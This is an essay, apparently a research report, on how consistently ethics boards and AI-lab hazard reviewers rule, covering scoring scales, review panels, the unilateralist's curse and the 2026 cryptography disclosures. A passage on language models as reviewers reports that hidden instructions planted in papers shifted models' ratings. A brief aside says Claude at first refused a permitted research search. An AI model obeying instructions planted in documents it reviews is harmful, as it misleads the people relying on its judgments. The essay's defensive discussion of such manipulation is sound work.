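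Such a tool could help when boards disagree because someone has overlooked a passage. In the English herbal medicine exercise, a good summary might have pointed members to what the researchers had already written about safety. It would help much less when members read the same passage but weigh it differently, as Ashby and Corley do with the question on suicidal thoughts.

Fukataki and colleagues left testing the models' ethical judgment and comparing them with a human board to later phases of the project. They also consider it inappropriate to put confidential protocols into cloud services such as ChatGPT, so a working tool would need to handle them more privately. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models as of late 2026, and a current one would probably extract the facts more accurately.

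### One opinion in place of many

The main objection to single-board review is that it hides disagreement between boards without reducing it. In England, one committee normally rules for all of a study's sites, so any of the twelve committees that reviewed the WHEAT trial could have been its only reviewer. Nine approved the trial and three refused it. If the researchers had applied to just one of the twelve, chosen at random, they would have had a one-in-four chance of refusal and would not have seen the disagreement.

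The table applies that one-in-four chance to an invented trial at ten sites, assuming that boards rule independently. In the last row, nine boards review the trial separately and the majority decides for every site.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given site's ruling is a refusal | Chance that the ten sites receive conflicting rulings | Chance that two similar trials, sent to different boards or panels, get opposite rulings |
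|---|---|---|---|
| A separate board for each site | 25% | 94% | 38% |
| One board for all sites | 25% | 0% | 38% |
| A panel of nine boards, by majority | 5% | 0% | 9% |

Moving from separate boards to one removes the visible conflicts within a study but leaves the other two figures unchanged. Counting only those conflicts would make the change look like a complete success.

The panel reduces the role of chance by combining several judgments, but it needs nine reviews of every trial, which is the duplication that single-board review is meant to end. Having several boards review one protocol is wasteful when nobody combines their judgments. Combining them would make the outcome more predictable, though not necessarily right. The three committees that refused WHEAT objected to opt-out consent on principle, and a majority vote would nearly always override that objection even if it were sound.

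Joint review, one of the options in the Indian survey, combines judgments using fewer resources. Representatives of all the sites' committees meet and rule together. Among the alternatives to separate reviews, committee members most often chose joint review (32 percent), while researchers most often chose designating one site's committee (30 percent). Although 56 percent of members and 63 percent of researchers expected disagreements in a joint review to be hard to resolve, the meeting would at least bring them into the open. But representatives who discuss a study before voting influence one another, so a joint review would reduce the role of chance less than nine independent rulings would.

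Supporters can reply that the National Cancer Institute's board reviews one cancer trial after another and builds up precedents, so its rulings on two similar trials should match better than those of two hospital boards. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how far central boards agree with one another or with their own past rulings. Klitzman's interviewees, who defended local review, thought that central boards varied widely in quality depending on who sat on them, but this was their opinion and they had not measured it.

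Sending all similar trials to the same board would make opposite rulings on them less common, but it would also concentrate power. Stephen Rosenfeld, who moderated a session at the HHS workshop, warned that a few boards could become responsible for a large share of federally funded research. Encouraging more institutions to serve as single boards would spread that power, but similar trials would then go to different boards more often.

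### Who chooses the board

If applicants can choose their board, they can avoid the strict ones. Under the Common Rule, the federal agency that supports a study names the board or accepts the lead institution's proposal, according to *Cooperative Research*, the Energy Department's version of the rule in the eCFR. Drug companies have more freedom in trials without federal funding. WCG points out that, under the FDA's proposal, a hospital would have to use the company's chosen board or stay out of the trial.

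This could make it harder to detect researchers searching for an easier board. If a company knows which three of twelve boards would refuse its trial and applies to one of the other nine, its chance of refusal falls from 25 percent to zero. If other companies do the same, similar trials will all be approved. In the terms used in *Noise*, the companies would have replaced noise, the variation between rulings, with a bias towards approval.

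Companies also have reasons to avoid a careless board, since a trial that injures people can end in lawsuits and a ruined product. Some of Klitzman's interviewees worried that for-profit boards have a conflict of interest, because they earn fees from the companies whose studies they review. That concern is reasonable, but these interviewees worked for rival boards, and their concern does not show how often companies choose a board for its leniency.

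The Cancer Institute has tried to protect its board from this kind of pressure. Nobody affiliated with the Institute may serve on it, members must report any attempt to influence them, and a contractor handles all communication. The board also publishes its minutes and writes to lead investigators to explain how and why it reached each decision. Outsiders can therefore examine its reasoning, but they have no second ruling to compare it with.

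A funder could restore that comparison at modest cost by sending a random one in twenty protocols to a second board for a non-binding ruling. That would have meant about 32 extra reviews for the roughly 650 protocols that the Cancer Institute's board covered in 2020. So small a sample would include too few refusals for a reliable kappa, but the funder could compare the boards' risk ratings and the changes each demanded. The funder should choose the second board itself and withhold the first ruling until the second board has ruled.

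## Consistency among hazard reviewers inside an AI lab

No outside funder can order a second opinion on an AI lab's hazard reviews, so a lab that wants consistent rulings has to build its own checks. It can borrow some from ethics boards and other fields in which experts judge research.

### Two rulings on weak cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a way to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard, and a faster attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic shared the HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June and showed advance copies of its work to the US government and industry. It then released both papers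 in full, with working code for the HAWK attack.

In December Anthropic made the opposite decision. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

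An outsider can see why the rulings differ. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and attackers gain nothing from breaking a version of AES that nobody uses, but people rely on the cryptography in the December findings. The rulings would be inconsistent if Anthropic had published one attack on a deployed system and withheld another just like it.

Besides clearing or blocking a paper, hazard reviewers can remove the method, delay publication, or share the work only with people who can fix the problem. With a model, a lab can limit who uses which abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

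### What labs have made public

Labs publish more about how they rule on models than about how they rule on research papers. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR had earlier found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, or levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. But a threshold for a model's hacking skill doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to publish a training method that would improve everyone's models.

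Anthropic staff have said publicly that they consider no field of research automatically safe to publish. They weigh the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress and have a formal review for difficult cases. They thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what they regard as safe.

Much of what outsiders know about how Google DeepMind vets papers comes from its own researchers. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that the company had introduced stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and refused to release others.

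Conjecture, a smaller lab, went further and published the full text of its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy aims more to prevent accidental leaks than to stop spies. It groups secrets by project instead of by individual insight, because a few secrets are easier to keep than many.

The nearest thing to a shared code covers only tests of what models can do in biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts information from such tests into three tiers. Under these tiers, labs should generally publish the research question and main findings, share detailed methods only with trusted experts, and keep a model's specific vulnerabilities private. For eight of the 18 kinds of information, however, the right tier can change with the result, so a reviewer still has to judge how dangerous the result is.

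No leading lab appears to have published a scale for scoring a paper's hazard or a figure for how often its reviewers disagree.

### How hazard review differs from ethics review

Ashby and Corley at least apply the same federal text. No comparable law defines which papers are too dangerous for an AI lab to publish, so each lab sets its own standard. American boards must also give rejected researchers the reasons for the decision. Hazard reviewers often can't explain their decisions fully, because explaining why a method is dangerous may reveal how to misuse it. A researcher who gets a one-line refusal has as much reason to be suspicious as Brant's applicants, but is less able to check whether the suspicion is justified.

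Labs can also profit from their own rulings. ITdaily reports that the papers DeepMind refused to release included comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab may also keep a technique secret to strengthen its own models, or withhold a safety method that it finds too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. If managers record such refusals as hazard rulings, later reviewers who consult them will learn the wrong standard. A lab should therefore record commercial objections separately and not show them to the people who score hazard.

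Study participants can usually read a consent form and decline, but nobody can ask everyone who banks online to consent to the publication of an attack. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) also points out that a lab can release a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. Withholding still has a downside, since defenders can't repair a weakness they haven't heard of.

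### How often judges of research agree

No published study seems to have measured how often experts agree about the hazard of the same AI paper. There is more evidence about how often they agree on quality. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, two committees judged the same papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one committee would have rejected about 57 percent of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepted a quarter of submissions, chance alone would have produced a figure of 75 percent. The kappa would then be about 0.24, close to the figure for the three English ethics committees.

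Reviewers of grant proposals are no more consistent. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites analyses in which two reviewers' scores for the same proposals often had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Reviewers could agree more or less about hazard than about quality, because an excellent proposal can be dangerous to publish, and judging the danger means predicting what strangers would do with it.

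The closest study of consistency in hazard ratings used an AI model as the judge. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, read the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology preprints selected by keyword search. The model scored each preprint three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria for content that someone could misuse. The researchers measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Agreement was lowest on whether an abstract revealed synthesis routes or details of weaponisation, which a hazard reviewer would especially want to know.

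A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. With any fixed cut-off, the two would probably flag very different numbers of papers. Sharma and colleagues did not check the scores against human experts on a large scale, so we don't know which model was more accurate.

### Scoring against fixed examples

A lab that wants its reviewers to agree should first make sure that a score of 7 means the same thing to all of them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, led work on *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, a guide for funders of biology research. Funders first use a few questions to screen out low-risk proposals. They assess the rest with longer lists of questions about how large and how likely the harm could be, such as whether the research could make a pathogen resistant to vaccines. A "yes" generally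 indicates more risk, but the guide has no numerical scale, so two funders with identical answers can still reach different conclusions.

A lab could follow the same order and end with a score from 0 to 10, with examples tied to the scores. The scale below is invented, though its first two entries resemble Anthropic's July papers.

| Score | Example of a security finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | A faster attack on a cut-down cipher, still far too slow for anyone to run |
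| 3 | A working attack on a scheme that nobody has deployed |
| 5 | A flaw in common software whose maker has issued a fix that many users have not installed |
| 7 | A flaw in common software with no fix yet, which only experts could exploit |
| 9 | A practical way to break the encryption that protects most online banking |

The lab would need other examples for biology and for training methods, and someone would have to check that a 7 in one field is about as bad as a 7 in another. Reviewers should also agree on the examples. Zhu and colleagues gave the model GPT-5-mini a reference paper for each possible rating, using only papers that had received the same rating from all their human reviewers. The model still overrated papers that people had judged weak, so good examples don't guarantee accurate scores.

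### Independent scores and a blocking threshold

Suppose a lab blocks any paper that scores 7 or more, and one paper has a true hazard of 6. For now, "true hazard" means the average score that a very large number of qualified reviewers would give. Individual scores follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds fall between 4 and 8.

The threshold is half a standard deviation above 6, so a single reviewer blocks the paper 31 percent of the time. Two reviewers working separately disagree when one blocks it and the other doesn't:

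2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43

They therefore give opposite rulings 43 percent of the time, although neither is careless and both use the same scale.

If four reviewers score the paper separately and the lab uses their average, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. The threshold is now one standard deviation above 6, so the panel blocks the paper 16 percent of the time, and two such panels disagree 27 percent of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84).

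| True hazard | One reviewer blocks | Two reviewers disagree | A panel of four blocks | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 31% | 43% | 16% | 27% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 84% | 27% | 98% | 4% |

Averaging reviewers' scores helps a great deal with papers well away from the threshold, but not with a paper exactly on it. A lab can make rulings near the threshold depend less on chance by adding a middle ruling. If papers that average between 6 and 8 are published without their methods, two panels that score a paper 6.8 and 7.2 will give the same ruling. Panels will now disagree on some papers near 6 or 8 instead, but their rulings will differ less.

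A lab that worries most about irreversible mistakes could block at 6 instead of 7. A panel of four would then clear a paper with a true hazard of 8 only 2 percent of the time, down from 16 percent. But it would also block half of the papers with a true hazard of 6, up from 16 percent.

These gains depend on reviewers writing down their scores before they talk. If the first speaker says 4 and the other three give the same score, the four scores contain little more information than one. Persuasive members had a similar effect on the ethics boards that Stark observed. Discussion is still useful, because one reviewer may know, for example, that hospitals use the software in question. The reviewers can score again afterwards, as long as the lab keeps both sets of scores.

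Reviewers can't do all of their work separately. Claude Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Four reviewers can't each spend a month on one paper, so they would have to rely on a single report about whether the finding works, and a mistake in that report would mislead all of them.

### Second reviews, past rulings and appeals

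A lab can test its panels by sending some papers to a second panel that doesn't know the first one's ruling. The lab would learn little from a purely random sample, because most papers are harmless and any two panels would clear them. It should mostly pick papers that scored between 5 and 9, with a few low scorers to catch dangers that the first panel missed.

The lab should compare scores as well as verdicts, since scores provide more information from a small sample. Suppose the two panels' averages for five papers differ by 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2 points. The squares of these differences average 2, and the square root of half that is 1, so the standard deviation of a panel's average is about 1. Four independent reviewers whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 should produce the same figure. A much larger figure would suggest that something, such as who briefed the panel, is shifting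 all its reviewers' scores in the same direction.

The lab also needs a file of past rulings that records the score, the reason, and the fact that would change each ruling. The July and December decisions on cryptography would make useful entries. Anthropic has also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. If a later attack broke all 24, reviewers who looked up the two earlier rulings would know to check whether devices in use depend on LEA. The entry for the December findings could name a condition for release, such as most important systems having moved to newer cryptography. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that labs could share a model's vulnerability more widely once someone has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

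A list of everything a lab considers too dangerous to publish would be valuable to a thief, so reviewers could search an index of scores and reasons while the methods stay in separate project files, as at Conjecture. Wasil and colleagues recommend private repositories with time stamps for unpublished findings. The time stamps could help researchers prove they were first, which might make them resent a refusal less.

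Researchers should be able to appeal to reviewers who have not seen the paper. But appeals tend to be against refusals, because hardly anyone contests a clearance. For example, a panel of four blocks a paper 84 percent of the time if its true hazard is 8. If the author can appeal every refusal to a new panel whose ruling is final, the chance of publication rises from 16 percent to 29 percent (1 − 0.84 × 0.84). If the lab instead averages all eight scores on appeal, the chance is about 19 percent. If safety staff also contested every clearance, and the eight-score average settled every case, it would fall to 8 percent.

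### Errors that all the reviewers share

The calculations so far assume that reviewers' errors cancel out. Suppose instead that everyone at a lab underrates one kind of danger by 1.5 points, perhaps because they all have the same training or all own shares in the company. A paper whose real hazard is 8 then gets scores that average 6.5. A single reviewer blocks it 40 percent of the time, a panel of four 31 percent, and a panel of sixteen 16 percent. Adding reviewers makes panels agree more often but also more likely to let this paper through.

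A second review inside the lab can't detect this bias, because the second panel shares it. Outsiders might detect it. Anthropic consulted academics to confirm its July findings and discussed the implications with government and industry. A lab could ask such people to score a sample of papers before they see its own scores. Wasil and colleagues recommend boards that include members of a lab's safety and security teams, who may be less keen to publish than the research teams but still work for the company. The lab can also record reviewers' predictions and check them later. If reviewers cleared a paper because they thought nobody could use it without expensive equipment, someone should check a year later whether anybody has.

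### Language models as reviewers

Models could supply extra scores cheaply, but in two studies their scores agreed more with one another than with those of human reviewers. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, had ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 grade 160 conference abstracts that human reviewers had also graded. On overall scores, the three models' agreement with one another was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while each model's agreement with the human reviewers ranged from 0.38 to 0.55. Sandström and Thelwall found a weaker version of this pattern with older grant applications. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another and 0.22 with the experts' scores.

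Models might agree because they make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, and a belief they all picked up there would affect every score. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES because it thought finding one was impossible. If four copies of that model had reviewed the finished attack, they might all have dismissed it as an error and scored its hazard near zero.

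Neither comparison proves that models make similar errors. Liu and colleagues used a different form of the agreement statistic for each comparison, and only two people graded each abstract. Human scores that scatter widely will agree poorly with any other scores, even perfect ones. Sharma and colleagues had two models rate biology preprints, and the ratings were far apart, so models don't always agree.

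A lab could test whether its models' scores differ from experts' scores mainly because the experts disagree with one another. Twenty experts would separately score the same thirty papers as the models, and the lab would compare the models' scores with each expert's and with the average of all twenty. If the models match the average much better than they match individuals, disagreement among the experts explains most of the gap. If the gap remains, the models differ from the experts in a consistent way, and the lab has to work out which scores are right.

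The lab also needs to keep authors from manipulating model reviewers. Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in papers and found that general ones raised a model's ratings only slightly, while instructions aimed at particular parts of the review changed them substantially. A researcher impatient to publish could do the same, so the lab should remove hidden text before a model reads the paper. It can also include old findings whose consequences are known, to check whether the models score them correctly. These should be findings the lab never published, because a model may have learned in training how the famous ones turned out.

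## Consistency across AI labs

Fixed examples and independent scores can make one lab's reviewers agree with one another, but that lab may still publish something every other lab would have kept private. Such differences matter more between labs than between hospital boards. A lax hospital board puts participants in its own studies at greater risk but doesn't endanger those at other hospitals. But if five labs hold the same dangerous finding and one publishes it, anyone can use it, even though the other four withheld it.

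The harm from lax ethics boards grows with the number of lax boards, but a single lax AI lab can do nearly all the harm alone. Once a lab releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it can't take them back, just as it can't take back a published paper. A lab that sells access to a model can withdraw that access later, though it can't take back what users have already learned.

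### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, but each may misjudge the action's value. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one of them overrates it and goes ahead rises with the number of people who could take it.

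One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite.

Suppose that five labs hold the same harmful finding, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the finding gets out 67 percent of the time. If the labs vote and accept the result, at least three of them must make the mistake:

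10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The risk falls to about 6 percent. None of these labs is reckless or leans towards publishing. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each agent's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero. A finding with a true value of −0.84 gives each lab the 20 percent chance used here.

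The calculation assumes that the labs err independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 20 percent with or without a vote. Labs hire from one another and read the same papers, so the real benefit of voting is probably smaller than the drop from 67 to 6 percent. The calculation also assumes that all five labs have the finding. If only one does, the risk is 20 percent, and a vote could reduce it only if the other four labs were told about the finding.

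### What a vote costs

A vote can also block useful work. Suppose the finding is a better defence against hacking, and each lab has an 80 percent chance of rightly wanting to publish it.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful finding gets out | Chance that the useful finding gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may publish | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| A majority decides | 6% | 94% |
| Any lab may veto | 0.03% | 33% |

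The veto makes harmful publication very unlikely but suppresses two thirds of the useful findings. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic judge decides for everyone, just as one permanent member can block a UN Security Council resolution.

A majority vote does much worse when labs are timid. If each lab had only a 40 percent chance of supporting the useful finding, a majority would publish it 32 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent if any lab could act alone. People who think labs already withhold too much therefore have good reason to oppose a vote. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is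 Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them.

They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. Whether an AI lab leans towards publishing or withholding probably depends on the paper. A lab has commercial reasons to keep a training method secret, but it could gain prestige by announcing a weakness in a famous cipher. This is a reason to limit votes to findings that could cause severe harm and let each lab decide on the rest.

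Someone would also have to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those able to act, but that could exclude a lab that avoided code-breaking research because it thought the work too dangerous, and the vote would then lean towards publication. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result. People who bank online would bear much of the harm but have no vote unless someone represents them.

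Labs that can't consult one another can still each demand stronger evidence before publishing, because each knows that it may be the most optimistic of several. For four agents, under particular assumptions about how often actions are good or bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 1. A finding with a true value of −1 would then get out about 9 percent of the time instead of 50, and one with a true value of +1 would still get out 94 percent of the time. But if only one of the four raised its threshold, the harmful finding would still get out 42 percent of the time. A lab has little reason to raise its threshold, and withhold some good findings, unless it trusts the others to do the same.

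### The cryptography findings of 2026

Several groups often hold the same kind of finding. Anthropic published its attack on the HAWK signature scheme on July 28, 2026. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Hengyi Luo posted a preprint, dated July 17, with a separate attack on HAWK that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. Luo's attack was weaker than Anthropic's and used different mathematics, but HAWK's weakness would probably have become public even if Anthropic's reviewers had blocked its paper. Anthropic estimated that each of its two attacks cost roughly $100,000 to find, which many organisations could afford.

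In the same post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found flaws that immediately affected systems in use. It thought academics, governments and industry would all need to help answer this question, and at least two labs needed an answer by the autumn.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause.

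Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said all three labs had. One said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and Google's work had practically stopped in November. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 5 did not mention a pause. On November 30, Anthropic published new results on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption, so any pause did not stop all publication.

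On December 2 the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In their joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld the details of the weaknesses they had found in older methods. They did not reach this decision independently, since both had reported to the same government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. This is good evidence that a common authority can lead two labs to the same decision, but little evidence that they would have agreed without one.

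The December 2 announcement shows that labs can usefully rule that a weakness should be announced but the method of attack withheld. According to Geo News, the announcement prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to stronger encryption, although nobody had released a method of attack. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. But attackers also learn from such an announcement that a search is worth their time. Google had earlier withheld an improvement to a quantum attack on a common type of encryption, and outsiders soon rediscovered it, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. Withholding a method may therefore delay attackers by only months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to stronger encryption by the middle of 2027, instead of taking several more years.

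### Different thresholds for the same danger

AI labs need a shared definition of "dangerous" to rule consistently. The 2025 safety policies of the three largest US labs define the first serious capability threshold for biological weapons as follows.

| Framework | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Give people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats |
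| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give people with low to medium resources enough help, in set scenarios, to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them |

The definitions are similar but can lead to different rulings. Suppose a new model helps a novice about as much as chatbots already on sale. It could cross OpenAI's threshold because it offers far more help than the tools of 2021 did. But a reviewer could reasonably place it below Google DeepMind's, since novices can get the same help elsewhere and the model might add little to the harm expected today. Measuring against what rivals already sell also means that one lax release makes every later model look less dangerous.

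The wording also changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the third new version since late April. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely. Two labs whose definitions matched in April could have had different ones by June without either intending it.

Labs can also respond differently after a model crosses a risk threshold. In September OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. At about the same time, according to Axios, Anthropic released updated models with looser safeguards, after customers complained of too many refusals. Medical and biological questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions, and some users could see about 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity. Better filters can stop fewer harmless requests and just as many dangerous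 ones, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had become laxer than OpenAI. To compare them, someone would have to send the same requests to both companies' models and count the dangerous ones that got through.

### Shared scales and shared test cases

A natural first step is for labs to score security findings on a common scale. If they all used the same reference examples, a 7 at OpenAI would mean about the same as a 7 at Anthropic. Labs could set different blocking thresholds at first if they published them, so that outsiders could see which lab was more permissive. But ethics boards share a definition of minimal risk and still rate the same study differently, so labs would need to test whether they apply the scale consistently.

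Labs could copy the test exercises of England's Health Research Authority, using either invented findings or real, unpublished ones about flaws that defenders have since fixed. An independent body would write the cases, collect each lab's rulings before any lab saw the others', and publish how often the labs agreed.

The published agreement figure would have to reflect the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five labs judge twenty test papers. Four of them agree on every paper, clearing twelve and blocking eight as dangerous, and the fifth clears all twenty. The six pairs among the first four labs agree on every paper, and the four pairs that include the fifth lab agree on 60 percent. Average agreement is 84 percent, but if all five labs held these findings, the fifth would release all eight papers that the others blocked. The body should therefore also report how many papers a lone lab would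 have released against the judgment of the rest, and which lab it was.

Naming the lab would give it a reason to reconsider, but also a reason to rule more cautiously on the test than it does in practice. The independent body could check for this by comparing each lab's test rulings with what the lab later publishes.

The most permissive lab may be right, since the other four may have missed how much a paper would help defenders. The labs should therefore give reasons for their test rulings, which is easier with invented cases because the reasons reveal no real secrets.

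### Reviewing a rival's work

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models to find safety problems that each company's own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse.

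Rival labs can evidently examine each other's models and publish unflattering results, including about themselves. But anyone could already use those models, so neither lab had to reveal a secret. Reviewing an unpublished attack on encryption would require sharing it with a competitor, which spreads the finding and may help the competitor's research. The reviewing lab may also have an interest in stopping a rival's impressive paper.

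The authors could instead describe only what their finding allows, for example that someone with a rented cluster could forge a certain kind of signature in a week. Reviewers at the other lab would score that description without seeing the method. They would have to trust that the attack works, but they could still catch a bias that everyone at the first lab shares, such as underrating how many hospitals use the affected software.

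### The NSA as a common reviewer

A government agency could see what every lab has found, so it would know how many labs share a finding, which each lab needs to know and usually doesn't. After both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported, officials could tell that keeping one lab quiet would not be enough. Under the unilateralist's curse, the more labs share a finding, the more cautious each should be about publishing it. A shared finding is also a reason to warn defenders sooner, since foreign labs may be close behind.

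According to Geo News, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant finding from AI code-breaking research. It is also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work in the field, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to claim authority over such decisions about encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case".

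The agency may already have a wider role. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. A single reviewer would apply one standard to all the labs it covers, but, as with a single ethics board, its mistakes would affect all of them. Outsiders cannot see the agency's reasons, so they cannot check whether it treated labs with similar models alike.

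The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a code-breaking agency can gain from a weakness that nobody repairs. In this case it warned the public sooner than the companies expected. Still, a body that regularly decides when to tell the public about broken codes should include people whose job is to protect hospitals and banks.

The strongest objection is that labs cannot control what foreign researchers do. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination on disclosure but doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within a country or a few labs. Goldwasser would delay the release of dangerous results without slowing the research. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the work anyway. One of the unnamed sources said the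 pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Bostrom and colleagues had already warned that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations and the most permissive country decides.

Goldwasser's distinction is a good guide for findings about schemes like HAWK, which become safer when more people attack them early. It is harder to apply to research on encryption that is already in use, because a lab can't know whether its work will produce a usable attack until it has one, and someone may then steal the attack.

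### How the United States oversees risky biology

Biologists have faced this problem for longer. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues cite both agreements as ways to counter the unilateralist's curse.

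AI labs would find it hard to copy either the microbiologists' pause or journal screening. The microbiologists expected to resume their work soon, and few of them had shareholders. Journals can screen only what authors submit to them, and Anthropic published its July attacks on its own website.

US government policy relied more on each institution. Under rules issued in 2014, universities and institutes that took federal money for the life sciences had to set up their own committees to review work with 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins. The committee decided whether an experiment was "dual-use research of concern", which roughly meant that others could reasonably be expected to misuse its results directly to cause serious harm. If so, the federal funder had to approve a plan for managing the risk. Two committees could interpret "reasonably" differently, as ethics boards do, but a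 funder that saw many plans could notice. However, if a committee wrongly decided that an experiment fell outside the definition, the funder would receive no plan to check.

A broader policy from 2024 kept the institutions' role, added more agents, and required closer federal review of work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It took effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so institutions had to apply rules that the government had already said it would change.

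An AI version of this arrangement would let each lab classify its own findings and send the serious ones to an outside body. That would suit fields where the lab knows the work best. But the biology rules depend on federal grants, which the large AI companies don't need, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. The outside body should also see a random sample of findings that labs classified as harmless, since a lax lab's mistakes would be among them.

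### Secrecy, rivalry and antitrust law

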